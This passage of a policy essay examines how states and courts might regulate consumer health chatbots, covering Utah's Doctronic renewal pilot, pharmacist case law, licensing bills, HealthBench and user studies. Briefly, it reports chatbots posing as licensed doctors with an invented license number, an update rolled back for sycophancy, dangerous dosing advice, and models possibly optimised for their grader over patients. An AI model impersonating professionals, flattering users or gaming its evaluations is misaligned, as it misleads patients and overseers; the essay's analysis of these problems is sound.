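The exam is probably the least useful part. GPT-4 comfortably passed practice versions of the medical licensing exam in 2023, so any leading model would presumably score above the human median now. The supervised period should reveal more, because patients often leave out information that an exam question would include. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that hospitals should also test each system on their own patients. He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as a reason not to rely on a vendor's good results.

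According to Penn LDI, Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for injuries while an AI had a restricted license or did riskier work. Liability would move to the developer as the AI gained independence. This is sensible, provided the clinician has a real chance to catch the mistake.

The Cicero bill imposes some real professional duties. A licensed company whose AI acts on a patient's case would have to put the patient's interests first. It could not show advertisements during a consultation, or steer patients to its own pharmacy without a good reason. But the bill's licensing process is very lenient. If the state misses its deadline, the company automatically gets a temporary license on its own sworn statement that it meets the requirements, whereas medical students don't become doctors by default when their exam results are late. Any rule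 that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need the approval of two-thirds of an advisory board. The bill also limits damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period.

The main problem for direct-to-consumer AI is coverage, because ChatGPT could operate much as before under either the Cicero bill or Bergman's proposal. The Cicero bill defines a clinical AI service partly by how people reasonably use it, which could close the gap left by device law's reliance on intended use. But it exempts most advice about chronic and non-critical conditions if the user decides what to do next, so a chatbot could probably discuss stopping metoprolol without a license. Bergman's example is an AI working in a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. He says it would look "less like a chatbot and more like a medical visit".

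### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has the closest thing to a working example, although it suspended licensing rules instead of issuing a license. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions there under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October. The charge is $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. A renewal works like this:

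1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine.
2. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. A newer prescription with a different dose sends the case to a clinician.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. If guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends it to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician takes over.

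The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement's list has 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners, and includes both metoprolol and paroxetine. If the woman with angina asked for more metoprolol, the pharmacy record should show her new antidepressant, and her dizziness alone should be enough to get her referred to a physician. That is much more than a general chatbot would do for her, though Doctronic would not take her pulse.

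The agreement calls for physician review to shrink in three phases. A physician approves every renewal in advance for the first 250 patients, reviews every renewal afterward for the next 1,000, and then checks 5–10% each month. News reports describe the later phases differently. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported on November 4 that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. So Utah has not yet tested AI prescribing without prior human review, the feature that made the pilot famous.

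Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

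These are decent figures for a first attempt, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. A case also counted as a success if either of two doctors approved, which can only raise the score. The state has started an independent review. Utah has since made a second agreement, with Legion, which the Utah Department of Commerce says requires a physician agreement rate above 98% in the first phase and above 99% in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists this rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum, and neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's.

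Doctronic must report monthly on renewals granted and refused, physician agreement, and complaints, and must tell the state about any harm it learns of. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found ways a hostile user might exploit the system. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

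The arrangement is weakest on accountability for mistakes. While the agreement lasts, Utah's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI renew prescriptions. It also will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber if that clinician never deals directly with the patient. For most renewals in the final phase, therefore, no one could lose a license over a mistake. The state can cancel the agreement at any time, which is a serious threat to the company, but cancellation would not help a patient who had already been hurt.

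Injured patients can still sue. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI, according to company officials quoted by Medical Economics (2026), although the agreement does not require it. But the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Oddly, the state noticed these terms only months after launch.

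The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the drug list and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal. The office had said the list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the proposed blood test suggests the original screening was too loose.

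The office acknowledged limits to what Doctronic can see. A full medical record may show that a patient's pulse has become too slow, whereas a pharmacy record shows only which drugs she collected. The office still decided not to require access to full records, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, it proposed that Doctronic recommend that patients connect their records or have a free video visit, and document the reason when a patient declines both. A video visit might detect a slow pulse in the woman on metoprolol, if the doctor thought to have her count it.

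### What pharmacists owe their customers

Pharmacists may be a better model for chatbots than doctors, because pharmacists give advice about medicines without examining the patient. Courts traditionally held that a pharmacist who filled a prescription correctly had no general duty to warn the customer, since that was the doctor's job. Some state courts have made exceptions, three of which fit chatbots to different degrees.

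In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy had Heidi Happel's allergy to aspirin and similar painkillers on file. It still filled her prescription for Toradol, a related drug, and she had an allergic reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy that knows a drug is unsafe for a patient because of her known allergy must warn her or her doctor. The court considered this a minimal burden because a phone call would be enough.

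This duty transfers well to a chatbot with memory. If the woman on metoprolol mentioned her angina in March, the chatbot should take it into account when she asks about stopping her tablets in June. Adding a sentence to the answer costs even less than a phone call. A court would still have to decide whether a developer "knows" something that its system stored but failed to retrieve. I would not excuse a pharmacy that left the allergy file unopened, and

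 a developer that advertises its chatbot's memory deserves no more leniency. A bigger weakness is that a duty based on information already held gives developers a reason to hold less. It also doesn't require the chatbot to ask anything, so it would not help a woman who never mentioned her angina.

*Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994) concerned a man who was addicted to a prescription painkiller and was refilling it much faster than his prescriptions allowed. Indiana's Supreme Court held that a pharmacist who sees a customer doing this with a dangerous drug has a duty to stop refilling it until the doctor gives explicit instructions.

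A chatbot with memory can detect patterns too, such as a user who asks how to come off an epilepsy drug and later reports seizures. But a pharmacist has dates and pill counts, while a chatbot has only what people type, which may be about a relative or a character in a novel. A pharmacist can also withhold the drug and phone the prescriber. A chatbot can do neither, and a user it refuses can switch to another chatbot. The most realistic version of this duty would require the chatbot to change its advice as the danger becomes clear. In this example, it would have to stop helping with the withdrawal plan and tell the user to get medical care at once.

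In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), a customer received a short list of side effects with the antidepressant trazodone. The list left out prolonged erections, which can cause permanent damage, and he suffered that damage. Massachusetts's highest court said a pharmacy normally has no duty to warn about side effects. But it held that CVS had taken on a duty to provide a complete list, because a customer could reasonably think this one was complete.

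*Cottam* may be the most useful of the three, because a chatbot's fluent, personal answer easily looks complete. When ChatGPT warned Sam Nelson about a combination of drugs and then suggested an amount, the warning may have made the danger seem under control. A workable duty would cover the serious dangers of what the person is considering, but not every side effect, since a long list hides the important ones. A chatbot that discussed stopping metoprolol, for example, would have to mention the risk of stopping suddenly. Because the ruling depended on how the list looked to the customer, a developer might try to avoid the duty by labeling every answer incomplete.

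None of these decisions binds courts in other states, and all three concerned customers who also had a doctor. That difference could count against extending them to chatbots, because a chatbot has no prescriber to alert, or in favor of it, because the chatbot's user has nobody else to warn her.

### Penalizing AI that poses as a professional

Several states have taken nearly the opposite approach and penalize presenting AI as a professional. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing care. The state's licensing boards can enforce it.

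ArentFox Schiff advises health providers that AI tools which diagnose, recommend treatment or write personal health plans could also fall under new laws in Delaware (House Bill 191) and Tennessee (Senate Bill 1580). That seems a broad reading of the Tennessee law, which is aimed at AI posing as a therapist.

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character Technologies under the state's Medical Practice Act, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots presented themselves as licensed medical professionals and that one invented a license number. ArentFox Schiff says commentators consider the suit the first state enforcement action of its kind. A case about false credentials is simpler than the injury suits, because the state does not have to show that bad advice made a particular patient ill. The company may well reply that its characters are fictional and that users know this, but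 a specific license number is hard to explain that way.

These laws address deception but not the quality of the advice. A chatbot that says plainly it is not a doctor has not impersonated one, even if it then gives someone a dangerous plan for stopping her medicine.

Claims of unauthorized practice go further, because they challenge the work itself. Winters and Nelson's parents both accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. OpenAI has no license, so the dispute will be over whether ChatGPT's answers amount to practicing medicine. If any personal advice counts, the claim would cover many useful answers as well as harmful ones.

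Proving unlicensed practice may not win an injury case either. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical license did not by itself show that he had treated a patient carelessly. New York later changed this rule by statute, but the reasoning remains persuasive because a license is evidence of skill, and an adviser without one may still give good advice.

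### Robo-advisers and a "robot lawyer"

In finance, a company can owe professional duties for automated advice. Robo-advisers, which ask customers about their goals and then choose investments by algorithm, generally register as investment advisers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state. They owe clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must give advice in the client's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. In 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on how this duty applies to automated advice. They told firms to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information and catch inconsistent answers. Regulators could give the same instruction to companies that offer health chatbots.

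The SEC also enforces these duties. In 2022, three Charles Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of clients' money in cash, from which Schwab profited, without properly disclosing what this would cost clients. The registered firms owed the duty, so nobody had to decide whether the algorithm was a person or a product.

The comparison with robo-advisers has limits, because a robo-adviser chooses from a fairly small set of investments and money can fully repair a financial loss. Securities law also distinguishes personal advice from general publishing. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of impersonal investment newsletters did not have to register as an adviser. A chatbot that suggests a portfolio after a user describes their savings looks more like an adviser than a newsletter, but it is less clear whether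 the developer of a general assistant is in the business of giving investment advice.

Regulators of legal services have mostly had to rely on other laws. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim, without evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. The order penalized unsupported advertising but did not require DoNotPay to meet a lawyer's standard, so it poses no threat to a competitor that doesn't claim to match a lawyer.

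In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, accusing it of practicing law without a license. The insurer says ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. Nippon is the woman's opponent, and it had to pay lawyers to answer her filings. Professional licensing exists mainly to protect clients, but this suit could take help away from someone in the client's position.

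### Punishing a company and retesting its model

Critics object that a license presumes a person who can be disciplined. A doctor signs a prescription knowing that she could lose her license and with it her career, a threat that doesn't apply to a model. Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's second-ranking official, also rejects the comparison with clinicians. In an article described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he writes that an AI agent is still "a technology product sold for profit", and that it can affect more people in a day than any clinician.

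Supporters can reply that states already license pharmacies and hospitals, and that losing permission to operate matters a great deal to a company. The Cicero bill licenses the company and requires it to name a responsible official, but that official would not count as practicing medicine and so would have no professional license to lose. A regulator might also hesitate to suspend a widely used AI, because doing so could leave whole counties without the service, whereas suspending one doctor inconveniences a few thousand patients. Probation and compulsory fixes, which Bressman and colleagues include, are more believable threats.

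The second major objection is that a model changes after its exam, usually more abruptly than a doctor does. The annual retesting that Bressman and colleagues propose would miss most updates to a product that changes every few months. The Cicero bill would require companies to keep a copy of every version for two years so that inspectors could replay a decision. But it exempts components the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models, which write the answers in many health apps. A stricter rule would tie the license to a particular version and require at least a short retest before any update reached patients.

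Utah's experience supports a third objection, that state boards may lack the authority or skill to do this work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live. It said every refill requires clinical judgment and asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that physicians were reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The board had a professional interest in keeping the work for clinicians. But the state later proposed tighter rules for several drugs after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, and their expertise would have been more useful before launch.

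A state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, though the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA not changing its position. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would amend federal law to allow AI to prescribe without human sign-off.

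Bergman thinks Congress should create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify clinical competence. States would keep control over matters such as supervision and enforcement. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that AI health companies also want a national license, because getting approval in each state slows them down. A single office could afford better experts than 50 boards, but it would still have to work out where to set the pass mark. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that nobody yet knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for a sepsis algorithm.

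Even a competent federal office would license only the services that applied, unless the law also banned unlicensed chatbots from giving personal medical advice. Under such a ban, the cheapest way for a developer to comply would be to have its chatbot refuse these questions. That would protect the woman on metoprolol from a bad answer, but it might leave her without an answer if she had no doctor to phone.

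## The case for open access with clear information

If a chatbot refuses to answer the woman on metoprolol and she has no doctor, she will probably use a search engine, ask a friend who takes the same tablets, or just stop taking hers. Supporters of open access think the chatbot should be compared with these alternatives, not with an attentive doctor, who would do better but isn't available to her. A chatbot that warns her not to stop suddenly does her some good even if it never asks about her antidepressant.

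They also argue that adults are entitled to information about their own bodies without a professional's permission. American law already partly supports this. Rules under the 21st Century Cures Act bar health providers from blocking patients' access to their records, so test results often reach a patient before her doctor calls. KFF found that 28% of people who asked AI about their health gave this as a major reason. If a patient may read her biopsy report on her own, it seems odd to forbid a chatbot to explain it.

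The FDA has faced a similar dispute over genetic tests. In 2013 it told 23andMe to stop selling health reports without authorization, partly out of concern that a wrong result might lead customers to change their medicines. It later allowed the company to sell several of the reports directly to customers, without a doctor, after the company showed that the tests were accurate and that ordinary people could understand the reports. General chatbots have so far not undergone this kind of testing.

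### People who have trouble seeing a doctor

A minority of users ask AI because they can't get care. KFF found that about a fifth of users cited cost as a major reason, which works out to 6% of all American adults, or some 16 million people. Younger users have the most trouble with access. Among those under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

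Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report on a West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among recent users in households earning under $24,000, 32% had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. Users reported other barriers as well. About a fifth of all recent users said a provider had ignored or dismissed them in the past, and West Health reports that 18% were too embarrassed to talk to a person.

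Even so, people with the least access to care are not the heaviest users. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, against 28% of lower-income adults. However, an earlier Pew poll, described by Healthcare Dive, found that 11% of uninsured people often used AI for health information, compared with 7% of insured people, and the gap remained after Pew accounted for age and income. The access argument is sound for people who lack care, but most use comes from people who have other options.

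Time of day affects far more people. In the West Health survey, 42% of recent users wanted help outside business hours. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside 8 am to 5 pm. If clinics close at weekends, about 73% of the week falls outside those hours, so people may not be especially likely to ask when clinics are closed. But a chatbot will answer at 10 pm on a Saturday, when the other choices may be an emergency department or waiting until Monday.

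OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state-by-state counts for a sample month add up to only about 555,000, so one figure may be mislabeled. Even in Wyoming, which had the highest share, only about 4% of health messages came from such places.

### What users say they gain

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% find it unhelpful. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 46% of users felt more confident talking to a provider, 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. The last figure deserves the most doubt, because people who skip a test rarely learn whether they needed it.

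The same survey found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of the AI's advice, and that 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe. Some of the skipped visits would presumably have been a waste of time, so skipping them was a benefit, but the survey could not distinguish these from the visits that mattered.

OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision in one eye. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned that it could be a hypertensive crisis and possibly a stroke. The mother's blood pressure turned out to be dangerously high, and she went to hospital and largely recovered. Companies select their success stories and plaintiffs' lawyers select their cases, so neither kind of story shows how often chatbots help or harm. But people who are harmed can sue, while those who benefit usually have no reason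 to tell anyone, so public discussion probably understates the benefits.

OpenAI's policy paper *Keeping Patients First* (2026) cites a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV. Patients who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's models were three times as likely to start the medicine as those who did not. People who choose to chat about PrEP are probably more interested in taking it, so the chatbot may account for only part of the difference.

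An experiment at a large public hospital in China avoids that problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their outpatient appointments and compared them with other patients of the same doctors. The study covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share who had a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The study found no sign of worse health in the short term. However, patients with access were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

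Chen and colleagues do not judge whether the patients were better off overall, since some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed and some of the extra tests may not have been. A bigger limitation for the access argument is that every patient in the experiment already had an appointment.

### How companies check their own answers

Supporters of open access still want checks on chatbots, but they rely on developers to test their own models, publish the results and tell users plainly what the product can't do. OpenAI has published the most about how it does this.

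ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. They note missing context, false confidence and failures to recommend care, and OpenAI turns their comments into criteria for judging its models. Unlike the professionals who reviewed answers in Google's and Alan's trials, these physicians help improve the model in general and do not see an answer before a particular patient acts on it.

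The best-known test is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A language model marks each answer against the list, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. For a question like the metoprolol patient's, an answer might gain points for warning against stopping the drug suddenly and for asking about other medicines, and lose points for ruling out an interaction.

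When OpenAI released the test, its best model, o3, scored 60%, while GPT-4o, the model in the *Winters* and Wan lawsuits, scored 32%. Models have since improved a great deal. OpenAI says every version of GPT-5.6, released this summer, beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test of difficult health tasks.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5 Instant, then the free model, with physicians. The physicians answered representative health questions in writing, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, a separate panel of physicians rated the model's higher for accuracy, completeness and communication, among other qualities. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for the context it needed. The result is impressive, but the physicians were limited to written replies to strangers, whereas in practice they could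 have examined the patient or phoned her the next day.

The company's most widely quoted figure comes from real traffic. In June 2026 it said that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not give the rate itself, so the fall could have been, for example, from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.3%. Even at 0.3%, a billion answers would include three million with a flagged problem. The automated monitors check for possible factual errors, so they could easily pass an answer that was accurate but left out the danger of stopping metoprolol suddenly.

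OpenAI designed HealthBench, chose one of its own models as the grader, and trains its models with the help of a similar network of physicians. Its models may therefore get better at scoring well with this kind of grader than at helping patients. Independent tests such as the *Healthcare & Medical Index* help with this problem. Artificial Analysis runs every test in the index itself, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58. But more than half of the index measures skills such as reading long records and using office software, which matter more to a hospital than to someone deciding whether to stop taking her tablets.

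All these tests grade answers without tracking what people do after reading them. Developers rely partly on warnings to cover that gap, such as OpenAI's advice to discuss medical decisions with a provider. This assumes people heed the warning and have a provider.

### Personal advice as free speech

Supporters also argue that advice is speech, and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech. The leading medical case is *Conant v. Walters* (2002). After California legalized medical marijuana, federal officials threatened to revoke the prescribing registration of doctors who recommended it. A federal appeals court held that the government could not punish a doctor merely for making the recommendation, even though a patient might use it to obtain an illegal drug. In a separate opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski emphasized the patients' interest in hearing what their doctors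 thought.

*Hines v. Pardue* (2024) is closer to a chatbot's situation. Texas disciplined Ronald Hines, a retired veterinarian, for answering pet owners' questions by email without examining their animals. Another appeals court held that his emails were speech and that Texas had violated the First Amendment by applying its examination rule to them. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court treated a Colorado counselor's talk therapy as speech and sided with her in her challenge to the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Developers could cite these decisions against a law like Illinois's, or against a rule that a doctor must approve every personal answer.

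These rulings do not protect careless advice. A doctor who tells a patient the wrong dose can still be sued for malpractice, even though she only spoke. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court cited malpractice law as an example of professional regulation that states may impose even when it affects speech. The free-speech argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on discussing a subject than against a lawsuit over a dangerous answer or a requirement to test a product.

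Courts also disagree about how closely to examine licensing laws. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train people without law licenses to advise New Yorkers sued by creditors. A federal judge ruled for Upsolve in 2022, but an appeals court threw out the ruling in 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's law.

Each of these cases involved human speakers, and it is unclear whether a model's output is speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway said Character Technologies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The attorneys Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that the First Amendment covers only speakers who know what they are saying when they say it. A developer does not know what its model will tell a particular user.

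Supporters can avoid this difficulty by relying on the listener's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court based its decision on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. By the same reasoning, the woman on metoprolol may have a right to read the chatbot's answer even if nobody counts as its speaker. This seems to me the best version of the argument, though a right to receive an answer does not obviously include a right to receive an untested one.

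### Safeguards that can change overnight

The most obvious objection to this view is that a company can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it likes. Even when a company means well, its product changes quickly. OpenAI published its health results for GPT-5.5 Instant on June 18, 2026. It replaced that model in ChatGPT seven weeks later, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

Commercial decisions also determine who gets the best advice. When OpenAI opened its health feature to all adult US users in July, paying customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called its strongest model for health. The Decoder's *ChatGPT will give you worse health advice if you don't pay* reports that free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored lower on health benchmarks. This complicates an argument that depends on the benefit to people who can't afford a doctor, although the free model was far better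 than anything available to them two years earlier.

Companies can also fix problems quickly. ArentFox Schiff notes that OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 after finding it excessively sycophantic. The rollback took days, which is faster than any regulator would have managed. But the update had reached the public because nobody outside the company had to approve it.

Published results at least give outsiders something to check. OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and corrected its HealthBench scores on September 22 because the company had misconfigured the tests. The card also explains that its main safety tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their error rates do not represent ordinary use. This is a fair warning, but the public still lacks the error rate for ordinary use, which would matter most to them.

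Chen and colleagues describe company guardrails as "self-imposed substitutes for formal regulation", and point out that one stated aim of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. If so, some safeguards exist because injured users can sue. Anyone who wants to rely on voluntary safeguards therefore has a reason to keep liability in place.

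Regulators can also partly enforce a published promise by acting against false claims, as the Federal Trade Commission did with DoNotPay. But a company can usually withdraw a promise openly without deceiving anybody. In *Keeping Patients First*, OpenAI accepts a ban on AI posing as a licensed professional and FDA review of higher-risk systems intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI says ChatGPT is intended for neither, so these proposals would leave its main product largely unregulated.

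Supporters could answer the objection better by making disclosure compulsory. A law could require developers to publish the results of independently run health tests for every version they release, including the free one, and to report actual error rates and any safeguards they remove. Anyone could still ask a chatbot anything, and developers already run many of the tests. Journalists, doctors and regulators would read the results, but someone with chest pain is unlikely to look them up before asking.

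## Can people use the advice correctly on their own?

The woman on metoprolol could get an accurate answer and still come to harm. She might leave out her angina, stop reading before the warning about sudden withdrawal, or remember only that the tablets can cause tiredness. A professional guards against all of these mistakes, so the case for keeping one involved is stronger the more often people make them. The case for open access requires people to do at least as well with a chatbot as with whatever they would use otherwise, usually a search engine.

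The other views also depend on whether people can use the advice correctly. If a good model is enough for people to make good decisions, regulators and licensing boards can test the model by itself, which is cheap, but if much of the model's information never reaches users, they have to include users in the tests. A developer that knew people often leave out important facts would also struggle to argue in court that this is misuse.

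### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of this question. The randomized study, led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten written scenarios. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and mixed the important symptoms with irrelevant details about daily life.

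Participants chose one of five responses to a medical scenario, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had revised each scenario until they agreed on the best response, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ as much as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

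When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

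The chatbots did not help, but their users chose where to seek care no worse than people with a search engine did. For most patients, that choice matters more than the name of the condition. The models were also mediocre at making it on their own, so better communication with users would not have been enough to produce good decisions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether each chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition at any point in the conversation, which makes it possible to see where information was lost.

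| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model received incomplete information or misinterpreted it. It fell by at least another 34 points because participants left correct suggestions out of their own answers.

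The research team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those participants added symptoms later. The chatbot suggested an average of about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. The conditions participants listed were relevant 39% of the time, barely better than a random pick from the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words, it correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

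Cheaper tests would not have predicted these failures. The models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and struggled with different scenarios than real people did. These results give regulators reason to be cautious about relying on benchmarks or simulated patients.

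The participants, however, were not ill; they were paid £2.25 to imagine that they were. A real patient can mention symptoms the scenario leaves out, such as whether it hurts to breathe in, and has a much stronger reason to read the answer carefully. But a real patient may also be frightened, and isn't given a summary of her medical history before she starts typing. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

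### Newer models and better questions

All three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that ChatGPT's current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study. The article attributes about half the mistakes to user error, which is a little unfair to users because finding out which facts matter is the first of the doctor's seven jobs.

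Current models do only part of that job. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that begin with a vague message and become more worrying. In one, a patient reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning. The patient later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose, which together suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication.

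Across the four cases and three models, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Most replies asked questions, but often at the end of a long message that a sick person might not finish. None of the models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. The woman on metoprolol would face the same problem if she mentioned only feeling tired and dizzy.

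A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the 9 cases to zero. Even with it, only one of the three models included a question about illnesses or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. The test was small and scripted, and it left out any instructions companies add to their consumer products. Still, it suggests that developers could fix part of the problem quickly and cheaply.

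*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by Google, tested the value of asking users questions. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a research chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose.

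Breda and colleagues then compared the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis that 1,228 of the users had received from a health care provider. The four versions that asked for more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the version that let the user lead. The standard questions worked about as well as the model's own questions. The users had real symptoms, so the study avoids one of the main weaknesses of the Oxford experiment, but it depends on users reporting their diagnoses correctly.

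A long interview is of little use if people abandon it. About 40,000 people enrolled in Google's study, and only a third completed a conversation, although many may have lost interest before the questions started. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people welcome being asked for context. Its 130 participants discussed their own health questions with both an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask for context, and rated the second more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued such questions even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

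Both Google studies deal with information that users fail to give the AI. They measured the quality of the AI's diagnoses and how much people liked the conversation, but not whether people made better decisions afterward.

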